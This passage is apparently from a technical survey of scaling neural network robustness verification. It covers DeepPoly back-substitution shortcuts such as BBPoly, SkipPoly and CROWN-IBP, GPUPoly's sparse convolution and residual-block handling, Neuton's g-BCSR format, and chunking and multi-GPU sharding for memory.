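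The true maximum of x11 is 5, so stopping one step too soon doubles the overestimate from 0.5 to 1. Nothing in the earlier steps indicated that the last one would help. A rule that stopped as soon as a step failed to improve the bound would have ended this pass at the first step.

### A limit on the number of steps

The simplest shortcut limits each layer's pass to at most s matrix products. A network with n layers then needs at most s·n products, and the complexity of the analysis falls from O(n²·N³) to O(n·N³). With a limit of two, an 18-layer network needs 33 products instead of 153, and a 36-layer network needs 69 instead of 630.

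The precision lost by stopping early depends on how much the remaining steps would have tightened the bounds. Zhong and colleagues varied the limit on eight networks with six or nine layers and measured the distance between the lower and upper bounds of the output neurons, averaged over images, radii and neurons. The distance shrank as the limit rose, but each further step back reduced it less. This is probably because a step through a ReLU layer also brings in the gaps between that layer's lines, which offset some of the cancellation. For x8 in the toy network, the gaps loosened the bounds more than the cancellation tightened them.

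Small average gains in precision can still decide whether a proof succeeds, because a bound must clear a threshold to prove a property. Singh and colleagues studied precision directly with Neuton, a compiler that turns a short description of a verifier into a program that works on whole layers. Changing the limit on back-substitution steps takes one line in the description, so they could run DeepPoly on 32 networks with limits from zero to the full depth. On networks with standard training, precision generally kept improving as the limit rose. On networks trained on adversarial images, it improved at first and then levelled off, so the later steps only added running time. Fully connected and convolutional networks showed the same trends, which suggests that the right limit depends more on training than on architecture.

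### Jumping over blocks of layers

A low step limit keeps every pass close to the layer where it started. BBPoly (Bounded-Block Poly), which Zhong and colleagues built on the CPU version of DeepPoly, gets further back with the same number of steps. It divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers and the ReLU layers between them. When it analyzes the last layer of a block, it back-substitutes to the start of the block and stores the resulting linear bounds as the block summary. A pass from a later layer can then cross the block in one step by inserting the summary.

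The summary needs no extra matrix products because the analysis already computes those bounds. If a pass from layer 16 is limited to two products, going layer by layer gives bounds in terms of layer 13's ReLU outputs, while using blocks of three layers gives bounds in terms of layer 9's ReLU outputs.

Each block ends at an affine layer, so a pass always crosses a ReLU layer just before it jumps. Zhong and colleagues chose this arrangement because the ReLU step often sets neurons' coefficients to zero, and BBPoly can leave the entries for those neurons out of the summary.

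In the toy network, the first block ends with x7 and x8. Its summary contains the upper bounds found earlier:

- x7 ≤ x1 + 2
- x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1

After the ReLU step, the bound on x11 is x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2. Inserting the summary gives

x11 ≤ (x1 + 2) + 0.5·(−0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1) + 2 = 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5

The largest value is 6, whereas layer-by-layer substitution gives 5.5. The difference comes from x6, which contributes to x11 with coefficient 1 through x7 and −0.5 through x8. Layer-by-layer substitution first sums these coefficients to 0.5 and then inserts the upper line x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, so x6 contributes 0.25·x4 + 0.5.

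The summary bounds x7 and x8 separately, using the upper line for x6 in the bound on x7 and the lower line, x6 ≥ x4, in the bound on x8. The contributions of x6 are then 0.5·x4 + 1 and −0.5·x4, which sum to 1. Both bounds on x11 are largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where x4 is 0. At that point x6 contributes 0.5 in the layer-by-layer calculation and 1 in the calculation with the summary, which accounts for the gap between 5.5 and 6. x5 causes no loss because its coefficient is positive through both x7 and x8, so both bounds use its upper line.

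The same calculation works for any neuron inside a block. If its coefficient is p along one route and −q along another, with p and q positive, the summary raises the upper bound by min(p, q) times the distance between the neuron's two lines. A stable neuron has a single line, so it adds nothing. The loss should therefore grow with the number of unstable neurons and the distance between their lines, and both tend to increase with the radius ε.

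With jumps alone, computation still grows quadratically with depth, because each pass has to cross every earlier block and deeper networks have more blocks. For deep networks, blocks of three affine layers reduce the number of products by a factor approaching three, but the complexity is still O(n²·N³). BBPoly can reduce it to O(n·N³) by also limiting the number of steps per pass. It suspends this limit for the last layer of each block until the block's summary is complete.

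### Summaries that reach the input

BBPoly's second kind of summary expresses the last layer of each block in terms of the network's inputs. To build one, the analysis back-substitutes to the start of the block and then inserts the previous block's summary. Back-substitution from any later layer then needs only the steps inside its own block and a single jump to the inputs. With a fixed block size, the analysis takes O(n·N³) time without any further limit.

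The table counts matrix products for blocks of three affine layers, assuming that all layers and the input have the same width.

| Method | 18 layers | 36 layers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full back-substitution | 153 | 630 | O(n²·N³) |
| Block summaries, no limit | 63 | 234 | O(n²·N³) |
| Block summaries, at most two products per layer | 32 | 68 | O(n·N³) |
| Summaries over the input | 33 | 69 | O(n·N³) |

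Input summaries also save memory. DeepPoly keeps the linear bounds of every neuron until the end because later passes need them. BBPoly can delete the bounds inside a block once the block's summary exists, and if it uses input summaries, it can delete the older summaries as well.

Jumping over layers fixes the linear bounds of more neurons too soon. A pass that jumps block by block can still add up coefficients at each block's first layer before it chooses the next bounds, but a summary written in terms of the input fixes those choices all the way back. In the extreme case of one affine layer per block, the method becomes forward propagation of linear bounds, which loses cancellations at every layer.

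### What BBPoly saved and lost

Zhong and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on the first 100 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The runs below used blocks of three affine layers and no limit on steps. A network called 9×200 has nine layers of up to 200 neurons. Each cell gives the numbers for DeepPoly, block summaries and input summaries, in that order.

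| Network | ε | Images verified | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×200, MNIST | 0.005 | 92 / 74 / 66 | 3.3 / 2.8 / 2.6 |
| 9×200, MNIST | 0.01 | 67 / 18 / 12 | 3.6 / 3.2 / 3.1 |
| 6×500, MNIST | 0.03 | 49 / 38 / 37 | 9.5 / 7.5 / 7.4 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 0.12 | 93 / 92 / 91 | 34 / 19 / 18 |
| ConvSuper, MNIST | 0.14 | 81 / 77 / 74 | 139 / 78 / 78 |
| ConvSuper, MNIST | 0.16 | 28 / 10 / 6 | 149 / 85 / 83 |
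| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 24 / 21 / 21 | 91 / 42 / 38 |

On the 9×200 network, the shortcuts lose too many proofs for the little time they save. At ε = 0.01, block summaries lose almost three quarters of DeepPoly's proofs and save only 12% of the time. They halve the number of matrix products, from 36 to 18, so most of the running time on such a small network must be spent on other work.

The results are much better for the convolutional networks (ConvBig and ConvSuper). Their times roughly halve, and the number of proofs usually falls by only a few. The clear exception is ConvSuper at ε = 0.16, where the number of proofs falls from 28 to 10 or 6. Training may explain part of this. Müller and colleagues list networks with the same names and sizes, and give standard training for ConvSuper and DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify, for ConvBig. Networks trained with DiffAI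 have fewer unstable neurons, so less is lost by summarizing.

Larger blocks recover some of the proofs on 9×200. At ε = 0.01, both kinds of summary verify 29 images with blocks of four affine layers and 37 with blocks of five, and the running time hardly changes. With blocks of five, this network has only one block to jump over, and the two kinds of summary coincide because that block starts at the input. The first five layers get exactly DeepPoly's bounds and only the last four use a shortcut, but jumping over this one block still loses 30 of DeepPoly's 67 proofs.

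For residual networks, BBPoly treats each stretch of layers between shortcut connections as a block. On ResNet18 at ε = 8/255, it took an average of 54 minutes per image with block summaries and a limit of four steps, and 16 minutes with input summaries. A ReLU layer counts as a separate step, so the four-step limit allows about two matrix products per pass. Full back-substitution took about 41 hours for one image at the same ε. For the image that took DeepPoly 29 hours at ε = 0.002, BBPoly took 22 minutes with input summaries.

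Both versions verified 29 of the 46 images that ResNet18 classified correctly. On ResNet34, a residual network with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, block summaries with the limit verified 21 of 39 images and input summaries verified 22. Input summaries were faster and at least as precise on these two networks, although they had been less precise on the smaller ones. The result changed because the block summaries now had a step limit, which stopped many of their passes before the input.

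On one ResNet18 image, input summaries also reduced peak memory from 20.6 GB to 11.4 GB. This experiment does not show how many proofs they lose on these networks, because DeepPoly finished no image within the three-hour limit. Scepter, by Singh and colleagues, has since used GPUs to complete the full DeepPoly analysis on ResNet50, which has about five times as many neurons as ResNet18.

### A jump that loses nothing

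SkipPoly, one of the new verifiers that Singh and colleagues ran with Neuton, jumps over one layer at a time. In DeepPoly, the lines that bound a ReLU are written in terms of the affine neuron that feeds it. SkipPoly replaces that neuron with its definition before storing the lines, so they are written in terms of the layer before the affine neuron. For example, if x8 = x5 − x6, then x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1 becomes x10 ≤ 0.5·x5 − 0.5·x6 + 1.

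Substituting this into the bound on x11 gives (x5 + x6) + 0.5·(x5 − x6) + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2, the same expression as before. The analysis still adds the coefficients of x6 before choosing a line for x6, and the final bound is 5.5.

SkipPoly's jump over a ReLU layer and an affine layer gives the same result as DeepPoly's two separate steps for every network. Let W be the weight matrix of the affine layer. For upper bounds, DeepPoly applies the ReLU step and then multiplies by W, which gives (M₊·U + M₋·L)·W. SkipPoly stores U·W and L·W in advance and computes the equal expression M₊·(U·W) + M₋·(L·W). An affine layer has one exact definition, so inserting it early requires no choice between an upper and a lower line. A longer jump would cross a second ReLU layer, whose lines would have to be chosen before all the coefficients were known, as in BBPoly's summaries.

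In the Neuton experiments, SkipPoly had the same precision as DeepPoly on all 32 networks, but it was at least as fast on only 16 of them, even though it takes fewer steps. On four processor cores, DeepPoly took 52 seconds to analyze a batch of ten images on a ConvBig network for CIFAR-10, and SkipPoly took 92 seconds. SkipPoly was probably slower because of how Neuton stores convolutional layers. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position of the image, so Neuton can store them once. Multiplying them by the ReLU slopes gives each position its own weights, so the stored bounds take more memory.

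ReuseCert, another verifier in the Neuton experiments, stores the bounds of each affine layer after back-substitution and inserts them when it analyzes later layers. These stored bounds go back to the start of the network, so ReuseCert resembles BBPoly's input summaries with blocks of one layer and loses cancellations in the same way. In the toy network, it would reuse the bounds on x7 and x8 and get 6 for x11.

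ReuseCert was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, and it took 25 seconds on the same ConvBig batch. Its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly. The version that Singh and colleagues verified with ProveSound can limit this loss of precision by using the stored bounds first and running full back-substitution only if they are too loose.

### Interval bounds for the hidden layers

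CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for all hidden neurons and back-substitutes only from the outputs. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed it for training, where the bounds must be recomputed for every batch of images.

With K outputs, the backward pass takes O(n·K·N²) operations, so the cost grows linearly with depth. On the ConvBig batch, Neuton's version of CROWN-IBP took 0.57 seconds.

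The backward pass crosses every layer, so it keeps all the cancellations. The loss comes from the lines it substitutes for the ReLUs. Suppose the output is ReLU(z), where z = x7 − 1. Full back-substitution bounds z by [−1, 2], and interval analysis bounds it by [−1, 3]. The upper line is then two thirds of x7 with the first bounds and three quarters of x7 with the second. Since x7 is at most 3, the upper bounds on the output are 2 and 2.25, while the true maximum is 1.

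For x11, however, CROWN-IBP gives a bound of 5.5, which is half a unit tighter than the block summary's. Interval analysis is enough to show that x7 is stable, and it bounds x8 as tightly as back-substitution does. CROWN-IBP therefore uses the same lines as the full analysis here and loses no precision.

Interval bounds usually get worse with depth. Interval analysis computes the half-width of a neuron's interval by multiplying the half-widths of the previous layer by the absolute values of the weights and adding the results, so positive and negative weights never offset each other. A neuron with 200 inputs and weights of ±0.05 gets an interval ten times as wide as those of its inputs. A ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, which still leaves a fivefold increase per layer and a factor of more than 3,000 after five layers. At that point almost every neuron looks unstable, and the lines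 around its ReLU are far apart. CROWN-IBP proved no images robust on the networks with standard training that Müller and colleagues tested.

Training can adapt a network to loose bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on interval bounds, then compared interval analysis with CROWN, which is normally much more precise. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval analysis failed to prove the correct class for 10.7% of the test images, and CROWN failed for 65.3%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 73.3% and 82.7%.

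Intervals happen to be tight for such a network's weights. CROWN's lines can lose facts that intervals retain, such as a ReLU's output never being negative, which is why the bound on x8 became looser further back. Zhang and colleagues combine the two during training. They start with CROWN-IBP's bounds, which are tighter at that stage and make training more stable. In most of their experiments, they then shift gradually to pure interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this left 7.02% of test images without a proof, compared with 8.21% in the best earlier result with interval training.

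## How does GPUPoly exploit the structure of convolutional and residual networks?

In convolutional networks, dense coefficient matrices are often mostly zeros. GPUPoly uses the network's architecture to determine which coefficients can be nonzero and stores and multiplies only those. The coefficients it leaves out are exactly zero, so this loses no precision, unlike partial back-substitution.

The neurons of a convolutional layer form a grid, with one neuron per channel at each position. A neuron's value is a weighted sum of the neurons in all channels of an f × f window in the previous layer. All neurons in a channel share the same weights, called the filter. The stride s is the distance between the windows of neighbouring neurons. Many networks pad the previous layer with a border of zeros so windows can extend past its edge.

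### Which neurons can appear in a bound

Müller and colleagues define the dependence set on the graph of the network, in which an edge leads from one neuron to another if the second is computed directly from the first. For a neuron x:

- D⁰(x) contains only x itself.
- D¹(x) contains the neurons with an edge to x.
- Dᵐ(x) is D¹(Dᵐ⁻¹(x)), where D¹ of a set is the union of the first dependence sets of its members.

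For a neuron in a convolutional layer, D¹ is its window in the previous layer, and for a neuron in a fully connected layer, D¹ is the whole previous layer. A ReLU neuron's only predecessor is the neuron at the same position, so crossing a ReLU layer never enlarges the set. Müller and colleagues therefore count only affine layers as steps. The first step is the initial bound, which consists of the neuron's own weights.

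If a bound contains only neurons from Dᵐ⁻¹, the next substitution replaces each of them with an expression in its direct predecessors, so the new bound contains only neurons from Dᵐ. Some of their coefficients may be zero because terms can cancel. Dᵐ depends only on the network's architecture, so GPUPoly can compute it without using the weights.

### Width and position of the set

In a convolutional network, the dependence set is a square block of positions that includes all channels, assuming filters and strides are the same in both directions. Its width and the position of one corner are enough to describe it.

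Suppose the block is W positions wide. The windows of its first and last neurons start (W − 1)·s positions apart, and the last window extends over f positions. Together, the windows span

W(next) = (W − 1)·s + f

with W = 1 for the neuron itself. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with three layers of 3×3, 5×5 and 6×6 positions and two channels each. The last layer has 3×3 filters, the middle one has 2×2 filters, and the stride is 1. For a neuron in the last layer, the widths are (1 − 1)·1 + 3 = 3 and then (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4. Its bound has 3·3·2 = 18 coefficients after one step, out of 50 neurons in the middle layer, and 4·4·2 = 32 after two, out of 72 in the first.

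The starting position of a neuron's set depends on the accumulated stride S, the product of the strides of all layers crossed so far. If positions count from zero and there is no padding, the set of a neuron at position w starts at S·w. For example, with two layers of stride 2 and filter width 3, the set of a neuron at position 5 covers positions 10 to 12 after one step and 20 to 26 after two. The accumulated stride after two steps is 4, so the set starts at 4·5 = 20. With padding, each step multiplies the previous start by the stride and then subtracts the padding.

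### Where the saving ends

In a stack of convolutional layers with 32×32 positions, 3×3 filters, stride 1 and zero padding of 1, all layers have the same size. Each back-substitution step widens the region a neuron depends on by one position on each side, so after m steps the region is 2m + 1 positions wide. The table shows this for a neuron near the middle of its layer. The last column gives the number of multiply-adds in the next step for each pair of channels, one from each layer. A dense product would take 1,024², or about a million, for each pair.

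| Steps | Width | Positions, out of 1,024 | Share of the layer | Multiply-adds for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.9% | 81 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 2.4% | 225 |
| 5 | 11 | 121 | 12% | 1,089 |
| 10 | 21 | 441 | 43% | 3,969 |
| 15 | 31 | 961 | 94% | 8,649 |
| 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 100% | 9,216 |

Much of this saving comes from the small filter. Each coefficient contributes to 9 positions in the earlier layer instead of 1,024, which reduces the work at every step by a factor of about 114. The dependence set reduces the work by a further factor, which shrinks as the set grows, from 114 after one step to 8.5 after five, and disappears after sixteen. For neurons near an edge, the set takes longer to reach the far side, up to 31 steps from a corner.

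Dependence sets therefore give a smaller relative saving in deeper networks. Suppose we carry one neuron near the middle of each layer back to the input. In a network of six such layers, this takes 15 products. The dependence sets they start from contain 575 positions in total, about 27 times fewer than the 15,360 in full rows. In a network of 34 such layers, the same procedure takes 561 products, and the factor falls below 2.

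In shallow networks, the cost also grows faster than the square of the depth, because later steps start from wider sets. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight raises the total from 126 positions to 1,708, a factor of almost 14. Both totals are still far below the cost with full rows.

In real networks, layers usually get smaller towards the output, and a neuron's dependence set soon covers a small layer. With the same filters, it covers an 8×8 layer after four steps. It then covers every earlier layer too, provided that filters are at least as wide as the stride. If the neuron is in a fully connected layer, the set covers the whole preceding layer from the first step. But the early convolutional layers tend to have the most neurons, and back-substitution passes from them are often too short for the set to cover a layer.

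### The convolution algorithm, loop by loop

GPUPoly performs one step of back-substitution through a convolutional layer k with five nested loops. At the centre is a single multiply-add:

M^(k−1)[a][b][c] += M^k[w][h][d] · F^k[i][j][d][c]

where a = w·s + i and b = h·s + j.

| Loop, from outside to inside | Range | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the coefficient matrix | Neurons under analysis | In parallel |
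| Positions (w, h) | Current dependence set | One after another |
| Offsets (i, j) | Filter | One after another |
| Channels c | Layer k−1 | In parallel |
| Channels d | Layer k | Summed |

Müller and colleagues point out that each row undergoes its own transposed convolution. A transposed convolution distributes each neuron's coefficient over that neuron's window and adds up the contributions where windows overlap, whereas an ordinary convolution combines the values in a window into one neuron.

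One example is a one-dimensional network that Singh and colleagues use to explain Scepter. It has seven inputs, x0 to x6. A convolution of width 3 produces h0 to h4, a ReLU layer turns these into r0 to r4, and a second convolution of width 3 produces the outputs y0 to y2. Let the two filters be (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, 1).

The upper bound on y0 starts as r0 + 2·r1 + r2. If h0 and h2 are always positive and h1 is unstable with an upper line of slope 0.5, the bound after the ReLU step is h0 + h1 + h2 plus a constant. The transposed convolution then places one copy of the first filter for each of the three terms and adds the copies column by column.

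| Term | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1·h0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | | |
| 1·h1 | | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| 1·h2 | | | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The result is five positions wide, as the formula predicts, and the calculation never uses x5 or x6. The coefficient of x3 cancels to zero but is still stored, because x3 belongs to the dependence set.

The sum in each column also makes the position and offset loops hard to run in parallel. Three pairs of position and offset contribute to the coefficient of x2, so threads working on them at the same time would have to coordinate their additions. The pseudocode in the GPUPoly paper sets the entry to zero inside these loops, which, taken literally, would erase earlier contributions wherever windows overlap. An implementation therefore has to clear the entries once, before the loops start.

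For a fixed position and offset, the other three loops form a dense matrix product. The first matrix has a row for each neuron under analysis and a column for each channel of layer k. The second contains the filter weights at that offset, with a row for each channel of layer k and a column for each channel of layer k−1. With 10,000 neurons under analysis and 64 channels in layer k−1, the product has 640,000 entries, which the GPU can compute in parallel. Each pair of position and offset takes one round, so a dependence set of width 11 (121 positions) and a 3×3 filter (9 offsets) take 1,089 rounds.

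Each row indexes its coefficients from the corner of its own dependence set, so one product can include all rows. The same index refers to different neurons in different rows, but the product still works because the filter weights are the same at every position. Absolute positions matter only for quantities specific to a neuron, such as its concrete bounds or the slopes of the lines that bound its ReLU. Early termination is easy to support because all rows have the same size and the index array still identifies each remaining row.

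The channels c are next to each other in memory, in both the filter and the result, so neighbouring threads access neighbouring addresses and the GPU can combine these accesses into a few large transfers. Standard libraries offer fast matrix products and transposed convolutions, but Müller and colleagues wrote their own GPU functions to exploit the sparsity of successive convolutional layers and to handle rounding errors. GPUPoly handles these errors by using intervals as coefficients.

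### Why the CPU version's lists suit a GPU badly

The CPU version of DeepPoly avoids most of the zeros by using lists of neurons and coefficients. This works on a processor with a few dozen cores, where each core can process its own list at its own speed.

A GPU runs its threads in groups that execute the same instruction on different data (SIMD, or single instruction, multiple data). If each thread processes one list, the whole group takes as long as its longest list. The lists also refer to different neurons, so the threads access scattered memory addresses. To add up coefficients, each thread has to check whether a neuron is already in its list, which takes a different number of operations in each row.

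GPUPoly uses the dependence set to replace these lists with small dense blocks of equal size. A row that covers 121 positions and 64 channels has 7,744 coefficients. A list must store a neuron number for each nonzero coefficient. In a block, GPUPoly can identify each coefficient's neuron from the block's width, which is the same for all rows, and its corner, which follows from the row's position.

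The block can contain zeros that a list would omit. If a ReLU is zero over the whole input region, its coefficient is zero, but GPUPoly still stores it in the block and multiplies it like any other. Müller and colleagues accept this extra arithmetic to keep the layout regular, which is reasonable on a GPU because regular arithmetic is fast and irregular memory access is slow.

### Residual blocks

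A residual block splits the network into two branches at its head and adds their results at its exit. Both branches can contain convolutions, or one can be a shortcut that passes its input on unchanged. The first dependence set of a neuron at the exit is the union of two sets, one in each branch. While a back-substitution pass is inside the block, the bound is the sum of two expressions in different layers, each with its own coefficient matrix.

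GPUPoly back-substitutes each matrix through its own branch. At the head of the block, both matrices refer to the same neurons, so GPUPoly adds them entry by entry and continues with the sum. Müller and colleagues describe this for blocks with two branches of equal length.

As an example, let t1, t2 and t3 be neighbouring neurons at the head of a one-dimensional block. One branch is a convolution with filter (1, −0.5, 1) and the other is a plain shortcut. The output above t2 is z = (t1 − 0.5·t2 + t3) + t2.

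| Branch | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shortcut | | 1 | |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pass has to do the addition before it substitutes bounds for the head neurons. Suppose t2 = ReLU(s2) and s2 ranges over [−3, 1]. DeepPoly's lines are t2 ≤ 0.25·s2 + 0.75 and t2 ≥ 0. After the addition, the upper bound on z contains 0.5·t2, and the upper line limits this term to its true maximum, 0.5. If each branch continued separately past the head, the calculation would use the upper line for t2 and the lower line for −0.5·t2, giving an upper bound of 1 on their sum. BBPoly's block summaries lose precision in the same way.

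Adding the matrices at the head of each residual block also limits the work, because a back-substitution pass then crosses each branch only once. Otherwise, the pass would have to follow every route from the output to the input separately. Each block doubles the number of routes, so a network with eight blocks in a row has 256.

The two dependence sets can differ in width, as they do here, so their coefficients must be aligned before they are added. Müller and colleagues don't explain how GPUPoly aligns them, but the formulas for width and position are enough to work it out. In the example, the convolution's set starts at t1 and the shortcut's set at t2, so the shortcut's coefficient goes in the second position.

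The same method works for blocks that shrink the layer. Suppose one branch has a 3×3 filter with stride 2 followed by a 3×3 filter with stride 1, both with one zero of padding, while the other has a 1×1 filter with stride 2. For a neuron at position w of the exit, the first branch leads back to seven positions starting at 2w − 3, and the second leads back to 2w. The second branch's single coefficient therefore goes into the fourth of the seven positions.

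Other tools treat residual blocks as a special case of a general graph. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes a backward pass in which each operation converts the coefficients it receives into new ones for each of its inputs. An addition passes the same coefficients to both inputs. The auto_LiRPA documentation describes a similar graph algorithm, which derives the bounds from the user's ordinary PyTorch definition of the network. This generality was unusual when Xu and colleagues compared existing implementations in 2020. They list the original CROWN code as limited to fully connected networks and the CROWN-IBP code to feed-forward networks without residual connections.

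### Patches in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA uses convolutional patches to avoid full coefficient matrices. Singh and colleagues group these patches with GPUPoly's dependence sets, as different data structures that exploit similar patterns. MathWorks documents the corresponding option for α-β-CROWN, which is based on auto_LiRPA. The default mode, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, while the alternative, "matrix", is slow but supports more of them.

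In 2021, Müller and colleagues argued that verifiers built on general frameworks such as PyTorch could not exploit this sparsity, and reported that these verifiers ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. The argument no longer holds for auto_LiRPA, which is still a PyTorch library but completed the DeepPoly analysis on most of the large networks in the Scepter experiments.

### Block types in Neuton

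GPUPoly's layout is specific to one analysis. Neuton has to run many analyses on the same code, so Singh and colleagues gave it a more general format, g-BCSR (generalized block compressed sparse representation). A g-BCSR tensor stores a list of blocks, their starting positions, the tensor's overall shape and a background value for all entries outside the blocks. The columns of a coefficient tensor represent all the neurons in the network, and each block covers the columns of one layer.

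Standard sparse formats fit this pattern poorly. COO and CSR track individual entries, which ignores the block structure. BCSR stores blocks, but they must all be the same size, while layers differ in width. All three treat missing entries as zero, but an analysis may initialize its concrete bounds to plus or minus infinity.

Each block also has a type that determines which numbers it stores:

- A stencil block stores a convolution's filter once for all positions.
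- A diagonal block stores one number per neuron, which is enough for the slopes of a ReLU layer's lines.
- A window block stores a separate window of coefficients for each neuron.
- A dense block stores everything and serves as the fallback.

In the small network with filters (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, 1), the block type changes during a pass. At first, the rows for y0, y1 and y2 all contain the coefficients (1, 2, 1), each shifted by one position, so a stencil block can store them as three numbers. The ReLU step then multiplies the coefficients by slopes that differ between neurons. If h1 is the only unstable neuron, with slope 0.5, and the others are always positive, the rows become (1, 1, 1), (0.5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The rows now have different values, so they need a window block.

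| Output bounds in terms of | Block type | Numbers stored | Entries in a dense block |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 to r4 | Stencil | 3 | 15 |
| h0 to h4 | Window of width 3 | 9 | 15 |
| x0 to x6 | Window of width 5 | 15 | 21 |

A window block contains the same coefficients as GPUPoly's dependence sets. In this example, neighbouring windows of width 3 share two positions, although the Neuton paper describes the windows of different neurons as non-overlapping.

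GPUPoly's algorithm stores separate coefficients for every row from the first step and has no equivalent of the stencil block. For a layer with 32×32 positions, 3×3 filters, and 64 input and 64 output channels, separate rows for all neurons hold about 38 million coefficients, while a stencil block holds 36,864. The stencil block needs fewer coefficients only until the pass reaches a ReLU layer with differing slopes.

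g-BCSR also has a general rule for the addition at the head of a residual block. In the sum of two blocks, an entry can be nonzero wherever it can be nonzero in either block, and two entries can share one stored number only if they do so in both. Where a block in one tensor meets a background of zero in the other, Neuton reuses the block unchanged. If blocks overlap, it has to choose between merging them into one large block, which may contain many zeros, and splitting them into smaller ones, which takes more bookkeeping. Singh and colleagues use a heuristic: Neuton splits a group of overlapping blocks if they differ along at most one dimension, and otherwise merges them.

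To measure the benefit, they ran eight analyses on Neuton's 32 test networks with and without g-BCSR. Without it, the runs took 11 times as long on average, and 30 more of the 256 combinations exceeded the 200-second time limit. Interval analysis slowed down the most, by a factor of 49 on average. DeepPoly and the other analyses with polyhedral bounds slowed down by average factors of between 2.7 and 3.8. These averages probably understate the benefit for large networks, because a run that exceeds the limit has no final running time to compare.

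## What can be done when the coefficients do not fit in GPU memory?

A convolutional layer with 32×32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. If an analysis bounds all of them in terms of an earlier layer of the same size and stores every coefficient, the matrix for the lower bounds has about 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on the graphics card that Müller and colleagues used. The upper bounds need a second matrix of the same size.

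| Contents of GPU memory | Total |
|---|---|
| Coefficients of the upper bounds | 17 GB |
| Coefficients of the upper and lower bounds | 34 GB |
| The same, with an interval for each coefficient | 69 GB |
| The same, before and after one step | 137 GB |

GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval, a pair of numbers, to allow for rounding errors. The last row includes a factor of two because each step reads M^k while it writes M^(k−1). Running the upper and lower passes one after the other would halve the total, and switching from single to double precision would double it.

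Dependence sets keep the matrix small at first, but they grow with every step. After ten steps through 3×3 filters, each row has 28,224 coefficients (441 positions times 64 channels). All 65,536 rows then take 7.4 GB for one side of the bounds, or 30 GB for both sides with coefficients stored as intervals. If early termination leaves a tenth of the rows, the 137 GB shrink to 14 GB, which barely fits on the card.

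The weights of a convolutional layer take up little memory by comparison. With 3×3 filters, those of the layer in the example take up only about 0.15 MB. In a fully connected network, though, the weight matrix between two layers can be as large as a coefficient matrix.

### Processing the rows in chunks

If the full matrix does not fit in memory, GPUPoly back-substitutes one chunk of rows at a time. It copies each chunk into the smaller matrix that it already uses to hold the rows of unstable neurons for early termination.

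Processing the rows in chunks gives the same bounds because no row depends on any other, and the linear bounds substituted in each pass come from earlier layers, which the analysis has already finished. After each chunk, only two concrete bounds per neuron need to stay in memory, so the next chunk can reuse the memory that held the coefficients.

Chunks of 4,096 rows split the 137 GB in the example into 16 portions of 8.6 GB. The number of multiply-adds stays the same, but a pass through 15 layers takes 240 smaller steps instead of 15, and the GPU has to read the weights again for every chunk.

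How much chunking slows the analysis depends on the chunk size. In GPUPoly's convolution algorithm, each round computes one entry per row and channel in parallel. With 64 channels, a chunk of 4,096 rows gives the GPU 262,144 entries to compute at once, which should keep it busy, while a chunk of ten rows gives it only 640 and would leave most of the hardware idle. Larger chunks also use each weight the GPU reads for more rows. Müller and colleagues give no timings for chunking, so how much it slows GPUPoly in practice is unknown.

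Singh and colleagues use the same idea in Scepter and prove that it preserves the bounds in exact arithmetic. Their proof requires that, for every operation in the chunked part of the program, selecting some rows and then applying the operation gives the same result as applying the operation first and then selecting the rows. Multiplying each row by the same weights meets this condition, but summing a column does not, because it combines different rows.

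The program also has to process each chunk all the way to the concrete bounds, because reassembling the full result after one product would take as much memory as before. Scepter estimates the storage each row needs and chooses a chunk size that fits a memory budget. The estimate leaves out some temporary storage, so actual memory use can exceed the budget.

BoxPoly refines only unstable neurons, so the number of rows changes with the input. Scepter's prepared code requires chunks of a fixed size, so Scepter fills the rest of the last chunk with copies of its final row and discards the extra results. With 1,000 unstable neurons and chunks of 300, it processes 1,200 rows and discards the results for 200.

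Other tools also work in chunks. MathWorks lists a batch size for "batched CROWN" among the settings of α-β-CROWN. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), a paper on removing one skill from a network while preserving others, computes its CROWN bounds in chunks and switches off gradients to save memory. Otherwise, the library would keep intermediate results for computing gradients, including coefficient matrices that chunking is meant to release.

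These measures are still needed on large graphics cards. In the Scepter experiments, α-β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 on an 80 GB card, while Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on the same card. The comparison is not quite even, since α-β-CROWN is a complete verifier that does more than DeepPoly.

### Splitting weights and coefficients across GPUs

Chunking does not reduce the memory needed for the weights, which still have to fit on the GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) address this problem in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They give the example of a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 GB. They adapted two techniques for training large models to auto_LiRPA and tested them on two 48 GB GPUs.

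The first technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs and handles layers in pairs. In the first layer of a pair, each GPU holds the weights for a share of the neurons. In the second layer, it holds the weights that apply to those neurons, so it can compute part of every weighted sum. The GPUs then add these partial sums together in a single exchange.

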